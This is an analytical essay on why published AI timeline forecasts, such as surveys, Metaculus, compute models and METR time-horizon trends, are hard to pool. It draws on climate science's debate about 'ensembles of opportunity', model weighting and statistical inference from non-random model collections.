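# Published AI Forecasts as an Ensemble of Opportunity

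## AI forecasts and how they are combined

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do something they cannot do yet. The forecasts that draw the most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In the field, a timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach such a level. Academics, forecasting platforms, think tanks and small research groups all publish timelines, and those in circulation in late 2026 range from 2027 to the next century.

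People who want one answer from published AI forecasts usually average the dates, count how many fall before some year, or use the gap between the earliest and latest dates as a measure of uncertainty. These methods treat the forecasts as an ensemble, a collection of estimates of the same quantity considered together. The ensemble contains whatever forecasts people chose to make and publish, with no overall plan. Climate scientists, who have the same problem with their models, call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity".

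### What a timeline states

A usable timeline has a target, a date and a probability. "AGI is ten years away" has a date but no probability, and its target is poorly defined. Most forecasters report a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the target will have been reached. A median of 2040 leaves a 50% chance that it will be reached later or never.

Forecast distributions are rarely symmetrical around the median. AGI can arrive before the median by only the few years that remain until then, but it can arrive after it by any number of years, so the typical distribution has a long tail on the right. One example is the crowd forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), an open question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. In early 2025 its median was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026, a quarter after April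 2038, and 1.7% after 2199. In a distribution of this shape, the most likely year comes before the median, and readers confuse the two. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a story, *AI 2027*, whose title many people took for a central estimate. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

Many timelines are also conditional, for instance on no war or regulation interrupting research. A reader who ignores the condition will usually get a date that is too early.

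### The main kinds of forecast

In expert surveys, researchers give dates or probabilities. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people with recent papers at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version October 2025). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. From 1,714 answers, they derived a 10% chance by 2027 and the much-quoted 50% chance by 2047.

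That second figure depends a good deal on the question's format. Half the respondents gave the year by which the event would reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Answers from the other half, who gave a probability for a given year, implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

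*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives newer survey dates from a standing panel that answered in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions, gave the same chance that it arrives by 2047. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

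Crowd forecasts come from platforms where anyone may submit an estimate and revise it as news comes in. The median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, one such platform, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. The median had already reached 2030 a year earlier. A Metaculus listing from after mid-May 2026 gives a median of November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

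A third group of forecasters builds models based on computing power. The classic example is the "biological anchors" model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the model first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. It does this through comparisons with nature, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime (as few as 10^24 operations) to that in all of evolution (as many as 10^52). The model then projects when somebody could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and a growing willingness to spend.

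The most prominent current descendant is the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. The forecast is their overall judgement, and the model is one of several inputs to it.

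Trend extrapolation is a simpler method. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a system succeeds half the time. In January 2026, Cotra extended the past trend to forecast the best system's time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasters usually make the same error of underestimating progress, judging by Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

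Written scenarios follow one path in detail. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, drew on extrapolations, war games and expert comment, and has two endings. Unlike a median alone, a scenario gives readers a sequence of events to check against the news. But it is hard to include in an average, because it describes one of many possible futures and gives no probability for most of its steps.

### Why the dates are hard to compare

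Grace and colleagues' respondents and the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters both put even odds at 2047. Readers might naturally count this as agreement.

The targets differ considerably, however. The 2023 question covered every task, including physical work, and required machines to be cheaper than people. The 2026 question excluded physical work and required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The later target is easier in these respects, but harder because the system has to be commercially available and because panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A footnote to the same post describes the target differently, as beating top human performance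 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The experts' median date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, which is 60% unconditionally. The unconditional median therefore falls between those years, perhaps in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions, but comparing 2050 with an unconditional date would show a gap of several years even if the forecasters agreed.

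Forecasts with similar labels can also refer to different things. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Its respondents, in 2012 and 2013, gave a median between 2040 and 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses almost the same term for a stronger standard, AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, and reports a median of 2030 from its own self-selected forecasters. A forecasting platform needs criteria that somebody can check, which narrows the target. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metaculus requires one system to pass a Turing test, show robotic skill and score highly on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming. Sarma and colleagues consider this a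 lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

The widest gap is within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and the pooled answer was 2116, 69 years after the date for every *task*. Occupations seem to be made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The survey team could not explain the gap. They suggest that the instruction about undisrupted science, which only the first group saw, may have mattered, that thinking about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver may have made people more cautious, or that some respondents may have pictured adoption despite the wording. The gap between the two phrasings is larger than most of the differences between schools of thought about AI.

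### Uncertainty about numbers and about structure

Even with the target fixed, a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The numbers that go into the model may be wrong, which is parameter uncertainty, or the model may contain the wrong factors and relations, which is structural uncertainty. Changing the numbers in a given model does not explore structural uncertainty.

The simplest version of the time-horizon trend is enough to show the difference. If H₀ is the horizon now and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is

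H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and it reaches a threshold H* after d × log₂(H*/H₀) months. Take H₀ as five hours, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on its release in November 2025, and H* as 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The ratio is 32, so the model needs five doublings. At seven months each, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, they take 35 months and end in October 2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred faster values, and Kokotajlo's was four months. That brings the date forward to July 2027.

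The forecast also depends on the threshold chosen. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the doubling rate he assumes.

A model with a different structure could have each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, because better AI helps to build better AI. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon reaches 160 hours after 29 months instead of 35. That difference is small, but the doublings keep getting faster, and after 70 months the horizon has grown without limit. The first equation can't produce this result with any value of d, so someone could run it with a thousand different doubling times, get a wide range of dates, and learn nothing about the second possibility.

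Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, count strong disagreement about how far the trend bends upward among the main weaknesses of the time-horizon method. They add that full automation of coding may not correspond to any finite horizon, in which case H* does not exist. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a model's error was in its parameters or its structure. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In November, they interpreted a new METR estimate as implying that factor. They looked for the error in both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

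### Pooling

Pooling means combining several forecasts into one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves, so their forecast of 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. The AI Futures Project took the median of its forecasters' medians. A third method multiplies the forecasters' odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root for n forecasters, and converts the result back into a probability. If one forecaster gives 50% and another 1%, the plain average is 25.5% and the odds method gives 9%. The odds method lets a confident forecaster move the result a long way, which is useful if the confidence is based on knowledge.

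Epoch AI used both averaging and odds in a 2023 literature review. Its dates are now outdated, but it remains a clear worked example. The review covers ten forecasts of AGI or of "transformative" AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would rival that of the industrial revolution. Five came from explicit models. Eight staff members each divided a total weight of one among these five, according to how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. Biological anchors, which gave a 47% chance by 2050, received an average weight of 0.50. A model based almost entirely on the fact that people have tried and so far failed to build AI since the 1950s gave an 11% chance and received 0.28. The weighted average of all five was a 27% chance by 2050, with a median of 2089.

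The other five forecasts were judgements by groups or individuals. For these, the staff weighted each source by how well calibrated they thought it was, and Epoch AI combined the odds. This gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045. The 44-year gap between the two medians cannot be attributed to the two rules alone, because the inputs also differ.

The combined forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each model. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. Applied to the same five models, the first person's weights give a chance of about 41% by 2050, and the second person's give about 16%. Epoch AI warned that its pooled dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the method of combining the forecasts.

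Epoch AI justified the average by multiplying the chance that each of the five models is right by the forecast if it is right, then adding the results. That sum is correct if exactly one of the models is right. Because the weights add up to one, they leave no probability for a future that none of the five describes. The ten forecasts also overlap. Cotra supplied both a model and a personal forecast derived from it, and Holden Karnofsky, another individual on the list, had drawn on several of the models.

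### Agreement as evidence

Sarma and colleagues focus on the shift toward earlier dates rather than merging the forecasts into one date, and they advise readers not to rely heavily on any specific year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 to 2047. The Metaculus median dropped by decades. Biological anchors originally pointed to about 2050, but gives a date nearer 2030 when analysts use recent trends. The consistency of this shift "across independent methods", they write, "strengthens the signal". Their table of evidence grades the shift high for robustness and specific dates low.

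The argument is good if the methods are independent, meaning that no shared cause would make them err together. Suppose that each of three methods has a 30% chance of moving its forecast earlier when it should not. If their errors have separate causes, all three will make this mistake together only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so a joint movement is strong evidence. If one cause drives all three, the chance is still 30%, and the second and third methods add no evidence.

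Sarma and colleagues themselves give some of the reasons for doubt. They call forecasting from computing power a young field with few independent models and modellers, and note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also cite, as further support, an "independent" European assessment that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. By their own account, its authors reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published that assessment too. It shows that a second group interpreted that evidence similarly.

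The shift may still be right. Researchers, Metaculus users and modellers could all have changed their forecasts because they saw the same new systems and correctly took them as a sign of faster progress. But the new systems would then be the evidence, and treating each method's shift as separate evidence would count them several times. The strength of the signal therefore depends on facts that can't be learned from the dates alone, such as who made the forecasts, what they had all read, and which forecasts were never published. Whether the collection can support the inference that Sarma and colleagues draw from it depends on the same facts.

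## The ensemble of opportunity in climate science

Climate scientists have argued since at least 2002 about what they can learn from a volunteered collection of models. A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It can't simulate every cloud and ocean eddy, so modellers represent small-scale processes with simplified formulas, and different groups choose different ones. Given the same greenhouse gas emissions, their models project quite different amounts of warming over this century. Anyone who wants one projection, or a range, has to decide how to handle these differences.

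### How a comparison is assembled

Most of the models in climate assessments come through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international programme now in its seventh phase. CMIP publishes a set of experiments with common inputs, such as a particular path of future emissions. Modelling groups run the experiments on their own models and send the results to a shared archive. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expect more than 30 modelling centres to take part in the current phase. Each contributing centre must run a small set of standard experiments, which show how its model behaves under simple conditions, but the other experiments are optional. Many of the results appear in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

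The experiments follow a plan. For the current phase, a specialist group designed seven emissions scenarios to cover the range of plausible outcomes, from a rollback of climate policy to cuts that keep warming close to 1.5°C. CMIP asked modelling centres to start with one scenario from each end of that range.

CMIP takes whatever the centres choose to send, so nobody selects the models in this way. The centres carry most of the cost, but Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, point out that the credit often goes instead to the people who analyse the results and publish papers on them. Computing time is also a constraint. In one of CMIP's consultations, *Fast Track v2 MODELLING analysis ANONYMISED*, a centre said it could run more experiments if it could use other centres' supercomputers.

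### Arbitrary membership and best guesses

The term "ensemble of opportunity" was in print by 2002. Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth used it in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, a paper for a seminar that year, to describe a collection made by "gathering together whatever models are available". Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008) remark in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model* that people use the term pejoratively.

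The standard statement of the problem is a short section of *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, a review by the climate researchers Tebaldi and Knutti (2007). The section contains two claims, which they present as aspects of one problem. The claims are worth separating because they cause different mistakes.

One claim is that membership is arbitrary. A modelling group takes part if it is interested and has the funding and computing resources for the requested runs. Tebaldi and Knutti conclude that the sampling is "neither systematic nor random". A systematic sample would cover the possible models according to a plan, and a random one would give each possible model a known chance of inclusion. Because the ensemble does neither, the share of models that give a result is not an estimate of that result's probability. The share could change in the next ensemble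 just because the mix of models was different, even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

This matters most when researchers calculate probabilities by counting models. In 2001, Räisänen and Palmer calculated the probability of events such as warming of more than 1°C as the fraction of 17 models in which the event occurred. With 17 models, one group joining or dropping out can change such a probability by almost six percentage points.

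The spread can also change depending on which models are included. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) plots the warming projected under three emissions scenarios by models in CMIP's third phase, which comprised 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. Uncertainty about warming should be roughly proportional to the warming itself, so the scenario with the highest emissions should have had the widest spread in 2100. Its spread was narrower than those of the two lower scenarios because fewer models had run it. When Knutti and colleagues restricted the comparison to models that had run all three, the spread for the lower scenarios shrank sharply. A reader of the original plot could have wrongly concluded that high emissions make the climate more predictable.

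Weighting the models by quality doesn't solve this. In Bayesian terms, the weights update a prior set by whichever models happened to be available. Strong observational constraints could outweigh that prior, but Knutti and colleagues judge the constraints to be weak, so the final distribution still depends largely on which models groups had the interest and funding to contribute.

The other claim is that each group contributes its best guess, and nobody tries to span the known uncertainty. Modellers adjust their model until it matches the observed climate as closely as possible, then rarely check whether different settings would fit the past equally well but produce a different projection of the future.

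Social pressure may narrow the results further. According to Allen and colleagues, no group particularly wants its model to be the outlier on a basic quantity, although about 5% of models should be outliers if the collection is to represent current uncertainty. They once suggested at a seminar at a leading modelling centre that modellers should build models that fit the observations less well. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, suspects "social anchoring" for quantities that nobody can measure directly, because being in the middle of the crowd is more comfortable, but he concedes that this is hard to confirm or reject.

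Arbitrary membership and reliance on best guesses can each occur without the other. If CMIP picked its contributors by lottery from all the modelling groups in the world, the share of models with some result would be a fair estimate of the share among all groups. But each group would still send its best guess, so the range would omit values that modellers think possible but unlikely, making it a poor guide to the limits of what could happen. If CMIP instead accepted any group that volunteered and asked for the most extreme models it could defend, the range might cover the plausible values well. The number of models at each value would still depend on which groups had volunteered, which would make counts and averages less reliable.

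### The climate sensitivity example

Tebaldi and Knutti illustrate the missing range with climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global average temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. This number results mostly from feedbacks in the simulated atmosphere, and modellers don't usually set it directly. In the volunteered models of the time, it ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5°C.

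Other researchers had estimated climate sensitivity without that collection. They ran simpler models, or many variants of one full model, and compared the results with evidence such as measured surface and ocean warming and the climate of the last ice age. Most of these studies found a substantial probability that sensitivity is higher than 4.5°C, perhaps as high as 6°C or more. No model in the volunteered collection came close to such values. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the collection's range was probably a lower bound on the uncertainty.

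The gap is a practical problem for people who use the runs as inputs. Someone who studies crops or water supply under every available climate projection will still miss the worst case if no model produces it.

The argument depends entirely on the outside estimates, because the models alone could not show whether 4.5°C was the edge of the plausible values or just the highest best guess. In 2021, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for climate sensitivity, which makes 6°C look much less plausible than it did in 2007. The old collection did lack coverage, given what was known at the time, but the part it missed now seems smaller.

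### Varying the numbers in one model

Some of the studies that reached high values used a perturbed-parameter ensemble, which climate scientists usually call a "perturbed physics" ensemble. Researchers take a single model and choose a range for each parameter whose value is uncertain, such as those in the formulas that represent clouds. They then run the model many times with different combinations of values. The largest project of this kind, climateprediction.net, has produced tens of thousands of versions of one model.

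This ensemble is partly designed. The researchers choose which settings to run, so they know how the members are distributed and can include settings that no group would submit as its best model. A small fraction of the members have the high climate sensitivities that were missing from the volunteered collection.

All the members share one structure, however. Knutti gives the example of a model with no carbon cycle, so it does not represent how land and sea absorb and release carbon. No choice of parameters will make it simulate what happens if warming weakens that absorption. A time-horizon forecast that assumes a constant doubling time has the same limit, even if someone tries a thousand values for it. The experts who choose the parameter ranges have also seen the observations that are later used to judge the results.

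Models from different groups vary in structure, which is the main reason to compare them. Unlike a perturbed-parameter ensemble, which varies the parameters of a single model structure according to a plan, a volunteered ensemble includes many structures that nobody chose systematically.

Combining the two would help, but it wouldn't produce a representative sample of model structures. Sampling evenly requires knowing how far apart the members are, which is easy for a parameter with a known range. Allen and colleagues ask how anyone could compare the size of two structural changes, such as making the model's grid ten times coarser and replacing the numerical method that solves its equations. One can compare the models' outputs, but there is no accepted measure of distance between the models themselves, so there is no population of "all possible models" to draw from. Palmer and colleagues also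 doubt that anyone could design a multi-model ensemble that samples the uncertainty properly, even in principle.

### Testing the archive against a random sample

Whether a particular archive resembles a random sample is partly an empirical question. Allen and colleagues made an early check with 19 models from CMIP's second phase. They measured how much each model warms by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if its concentration rises by 1% a year. They then compared the results with a probability distribution for the same quantity, estimated separately from 20th-century observations. If the models had represented the behaviour consistent with the observations, about half of them should have fallen in the upper half of the distribution, but only two did. Independent random draws would put two or fewer there about once in 2,700 tries. Allen and colleagues reasoned that either the estimate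 from observations should be lowered because most models fall below it, or the sample of models is biased. They favoured the second explanation, though the test alone can't rule out an error in the estimate.

Palmer and colleagues compared 18 later models with observed temperatures from 1971 to 1990. For each place, they found the temperature below which the coldest third of observed seasons fell. A third of the simulated seasons should also have fallen below it. This held, within sampling error, for only 16% of the globe in June to August and 19% in December to February. The result shows that, for raw temperatures, the fraction of models that simulate an outcome is a poor estimate of its probability. It is weaker evidence on whether the spread is too narrow, because a model that is too cold everywhere also fails the test.

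In the most direct test, *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multimodel Ensemble*, Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015) showed that the distribution of models in the archive from CMIP's fifth phase is not consistent with a random sample. Modeling groups share code, input data and the observations they use to check their models, so some models resemble each other far more than separate draws would. According to the paper, the average and the spread may both be biased as a result, and the number of models overstates how much information they contain. Correlations between variables can also appear merely because the archive contains copies, and researchers may mistake them for physical relationships.

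A formula shows how much the overlap costs. Let σ be the typical error of one model and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two models. The typical error of an average of N models is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the error of their mean shrinks towards zero as N grows. With 22 models, it would be 21% of σ. If ρ is 0.3, it would be 58% of σ with 22 models, and adding more models would not bring it below 55%.

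The second case is close to what Knutti and colleagues found for present-day temperature. More than half of the typical error would remain after averaging any number of models of the same quality, and most of the improvement came from the first five. Errors were correlated as highly as 0.9 for some pairs of models from the same institution. Knutti cites estimates that the whole archive behaved like five to ten independent models. These figures come from measurable errors in simulating today's climate. Nobody knows how strongly the models' errors about the future are correlated.

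The tests rule out treating 20 or 30 models as that many random, separate pieces of evidence. They do not settle whether the archive's spread is too wide or too narrow, and Annan and Hargreaves have defended the spread as a reasonable guide to uncertainty.

### Model democracy

For a long time, climate scientists usually combined models by giving each one equal weight, which critics call "model democracy". Knutti traces the phrase to Vladimir Kattsov, who spoke of the end of model democracy at an IPCC meeting in 2006. Knutti compares the practice to planning a garden party by checking a newspaper's weather forecast, looking at the sky and asking the farmer next door. Checking two more newspapers would add little confidence, because all newspapers get their forecasts from the same few weather models, but with equal weighting the three newspapers together would count three times as much as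 the farmer.

There is a reasonable case for weighting climate models equally. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) argued that the average should beat the individual models to the extent that their errors are independent. In practice, the average matches the observed climate better than almost any single model, even though the errors are only partly independent. Gavin Schmidt writes in *Model Independence Day* (2018) that nobody considers equal weighting optimal, but that no general method has been shown to be better. Hundreds of papers select or weight models by some measure of quality, and the resulting projection is almost always close to that of the full set. Schmidt says this is because researchers often don't check whether their measure of quality is related to the quantity they are predicting.

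Weighting can also do harm. An influential method by Giorgi and Mearns gave more weight to models that reproduced the current climate well and to models that agreed with the others. Tebaldi and Knutti compare its results with simple counts of the models. For winter warming of more than 3°C around the Mediterranean by the end of the century, under one emissions scenario, the count gave a probability of 33% and the weighted method gave 1%. For more than 5°C in northern Asia, the figures were 67% and 100%. The method had turned moderate disagreement into near certainty, partly by rewarding agreement. Rewarding agreement is justified only if the models agree because they are right, but they may agree because they share code and assumptions.

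Even weights that depend only on observations can produce false precision if modellers have already used the same observations. In a simple case that Allen and colleagues work through, measurements constrain some property of clouds to a normal distribution with variance σ², and modellers who know the measurements have built a set of models with exactly that distribution. An analyst then weights each model by its fit to the measurements. This multiplies two identical bell curves, which gives a narrower one with variance σ²/2, even though nobody has measured anything new.

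The crudest way to weight models is to discard outliers. According to Tebaldi and Knutti, two models were left out during the writing of the IPCC's 2001 report because their climate sensitivity was very high. Knutti recommends nearly the opposite, since he thinks the field would probably learn more from an extreme model, and from seeing whether it fails, than from another model in the middle of the range. He considers dropping a few models that violate basic physics less controversial than agreeing on which model is best. He also warns against treating a narrower spread as progress, because tuning and peer pressure can narrow it without improving understanding.

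### Models that run hot

In the next large collection, from CMIP's sixth phase, climate sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and several models were above the range of 2 to 5°C that the IPCC considered very likely in 2021. The volunteered models of 2007 had stopped short of values that other evidence supported. Some of the new models went beyond what the evidence supported, and weighting every model equally would have raised the average projection. An ensemble of opportunity can therefore be too narrow in one round and too wide, or off to one side, in the next. Tebaldi and Knutti's judgement that the range is a minimum applied to the models of their time.

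The IPCC's 2021 report based its range for future global temperature on several lines of evidence, including the models, the observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that the same report also used observations to constrain its ranges for ocean heat uptake and sea-level rise. According to Schmidt, the previous report relied on selected models only for its projections of Arctic sea ice, where the amount of ice a model starts with is clearly linked to the amount it later loses.

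Correcting for hot models takes more than removing those at the top of the range. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes a method that weights each model by its agreement with historical records, so models with a warm bias count for less. The weighted projections were still higher than the unweighted ones. Presumably some models that ran too cool in the past also lost weight. A model's sensitivity is distinct from its fit to past temperatures, because a model can match the 20th century through errors that cancel, as Tebaldi and Knutti had already pointed out.

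Outside global temperature and a few related quantities, researchers still weight models equally. *ClimateBench v2.0* reports that equal weighting persists despite growing evidence against it, and that researchers still struggle to constrain projections of rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extreme weather. The IPCC could override the models' temperature projections because it had a long record of measurements and a physical account of how past warming relates to future warming. For most other quantities, scientists don't agree on how present observations should constrain projections, so the projections still depend largely on which models groups chose to submit.

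## Whether AI forecasts can be treated as a sample

The argument that published AI forecasts are also an ensemble of opportunity, and that nobody can simply treat them as a sample, has four premises:

1. A review of AI forecasts contains only those that someone chose to make, was able to make, and published.
2. Whether that happens depends on more than how plausible the forecast is.
3. The other things it depends on are related to what the forecast predicts or assumes.
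4. In that case, the share of forecasts with a given result, their average and their spread yield probabilities only if someone knows how the selection worked or can show that it did no harm.

If all four are true, nobody should infer a probability from a review of AI forecasts without an account of how those forecasts came to exist, though any single forecast in the review could still be excellent.

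### How forecasts get into a review

Almost by definition, reviews contain only published forecasts, and the reviewer then chooses among those. 80,000 Hours' 2025 review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compares five types of expert because it finds no single group that can say when AGI will arrive, only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

Surveys do sample a population, but it is a population of researchers. Grace and colleagues approached researchers according to a stated rule, and if the people who answered resemble those who didn't, the results are a fair estimate of what such researchers believe. Even if a survey measured exactly how many of them expect AGI by 2047, the chance that they are right could still be almost anything.

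Even a plausible outcome gets forecast only if somebody has the time, the skill, a method and usually the funding. Sarma and colleagues point out that trend extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, so a sudden halt in progress may be plausible and still have few forecasts, because nobody knows how to calculate a date for it. Some well-informed people also have reasons to stay silent. The companies that build AI have the best data on how much it already speeds up AI research, and they presumably keep forecasts based on that data private.

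The most important claim is that selection is related to content. If it were false, the missing forecasts would resemble the published ones, and a review would be less precise but not skewed. Epoch AI's 2023 review found a pattern that supports the claim, though in only five models. "Inside-view" models, which reason from the factors that drive AI progress, gave earlier dates than "outside-view" models, which treat AI as one more case in a class of past cases. Anything that leads people to build one kind of model more often than the other, such as their training or the data they have, will therefore move the average date, even if nobody chooses a model for the date it gives.

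Sarma and colleagues also suggest that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that the narrow targets on forecasting platforms probably make the dates there earlier. Nobody has measured how large these effects are. They don't establish that published dates are too early, since Todd found that forecasters have underestimated near-term progress more often than they have overestimated it.

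The last premise is the one philosophers and statisticians would dispute. Pollsters routinely correct for known selection. If young voters answer half as often as old ones, the pollster counts each young respondent twice. This correction requires response rates, which nobody has for AI forecasts because nobody knows how many people worked out a date and didn't publish it. One objection is that even perfect knowledge of the selection would not be enough for valid inference, and another is that valid inference may not require that knowledge.

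### No population of plausible models

Pollsters can correct an unrepresentative sample because it is drawn from a population of voters that exists independently of the poll. Plausible models of how AI develops do not form such a population, and neither do plausible climate models.

Climate researchers who need such a population have had to assume one. Jewson and Hawkins (2010), in *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles*, treat their models as draws from "an infinite population of all possible models" with the same error statistics. They also assume, "perhaps somewhat optimistically", that the mean of this population is the true future climate. The second assumption matters because the average of a large random sample approaches the average of its population, which is useful only if that average is close to the truth.

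The philosopher Corey Dethier sees a deeper problem than the lack of random sampling. In a talk, *Statistically-Indistinguishable Ensembles and the Evaluation of Climate Models*, Dethier (2020) argued that nobody can say how to build a collection of models fairly without knowing what constrains the set of possible models. Building one model for every possibility is impractical, and counting the results would mislead unless the possibilities were equally likely. Varying each component of a model separately works only if the components are independent.

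AI forecasts depend on questions such as whether spending on computing power will keep rising, whether today's methods are sufficient for AGI, and whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. These three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, and someone could commission a forecast for each. But the answers are linked. If AI greatly speeds up research, investors will probably keep spending, so some combinations are much more likely than others. The share of the eight forecasts that predict an outcome would therefore not give the probability of that outcome.

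The count also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "archetypes": people who expect AGI from scaling up current methods, people who think it needs new ideas, and people who doubt that it will transform the economy quickly. When they tabulate the assumptions behind these positions, they split the second group into nearer-term and more sceptical wings, which makes the scaling view one position in four instead of one in three.

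This objection makes matters worse for anyone who wants to count forecasts, but it also creates a difficulty for critics, who have to say what population the published forecasts are a biased sample of. They can name a real, finite population, such as all the AI researchers at work today or all the dates that people have privately worked out. Or they can drop the population and compare the forecasts with the outcome, calling them biased if they tend to miss in the same direction. Neither answer needs a population of all possible models, so the criticism still holds. But it is really about how the forecasts relate to what will happen, and random sampling is one way to learn about that.

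### Inference without random sampling

Dethier (2022), in *When is an ensemble like a sample?*, argues that this relation is all that matters. Statisticians can justify an inference by how they collected the data, for example by drawing names at random (the "design-based" approach). They can also justify it by a statistical model, an explicit account of how probable the data would be for each possible value of the unknown quantity (the "model-based" approach). Dethier defends the model-based approach, partly because it explains why statistics works in cases where nobody samples anything.

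One such case is measuring the Earth's radius with a pendulum. The pendulum's period depends on gravity, and gravity depends on the distance to the Earth's centre. Repeated readings differ because of many small disturbances. There is no population of readings to draw from, but a physicist can still write

reading = r + e

where r is the radius and e is a random error, and estimate r from the readings. If the physicist moved the pendulum between readings, this model would be wrong, because the distance to the centre varies from place to place. The remedy would be a better model, in which r depends on location. In Dethier's view, random sampling is valuable because it makes the right model easy to justify. Without it, researchers have to make the case each time.

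Dethier's main example is climate "fingerprinting", which estimates how much of the observed warming each cause produced. Greenhouse gases, for instance, warm some parts of the atmosphere more than others, in a characteristic pattern. Researchers look for the mix of patterns that best matches the observed changes:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Here Y is the observed pattern of warming, each X is the pattern expected from one cause, and each β measures that cause's contribution. The expected patterns come from climate models whose results differ, and an ordinary regression doesn't account for the differences. "Errors-in-variables" methods replace each X with a probability distribution calculated from the ensemble.

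To calculate it, researchers must decide how the models relate to the truth. The models might be scattered around the truth, so that their average approaches it as more models join. Or the truth might be like another draw from the same distribution as the models, in which case it can lie anywhere within their spread. Comparisons with observational data favoured the second relation, so researchers used it. When others tested a version of the method on data with known properties, it was generally more accurate than methods that did not use an ensemble, so a volunteered, non-random collection of models had supported a useful statistical inference.

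Dethier calls this a proof of concept and doesn't claim that it generalises. Most of the literature takes the opposite view. Dethier acknowledges in a later paper that critics usually reject statistics on climate ensembles because the models are not independent enough, and lists only Dethier's own work as an exception. But this objection doesn't refute the defence, which allows the models to be dependent if the statistical model describes their dependence correctly.

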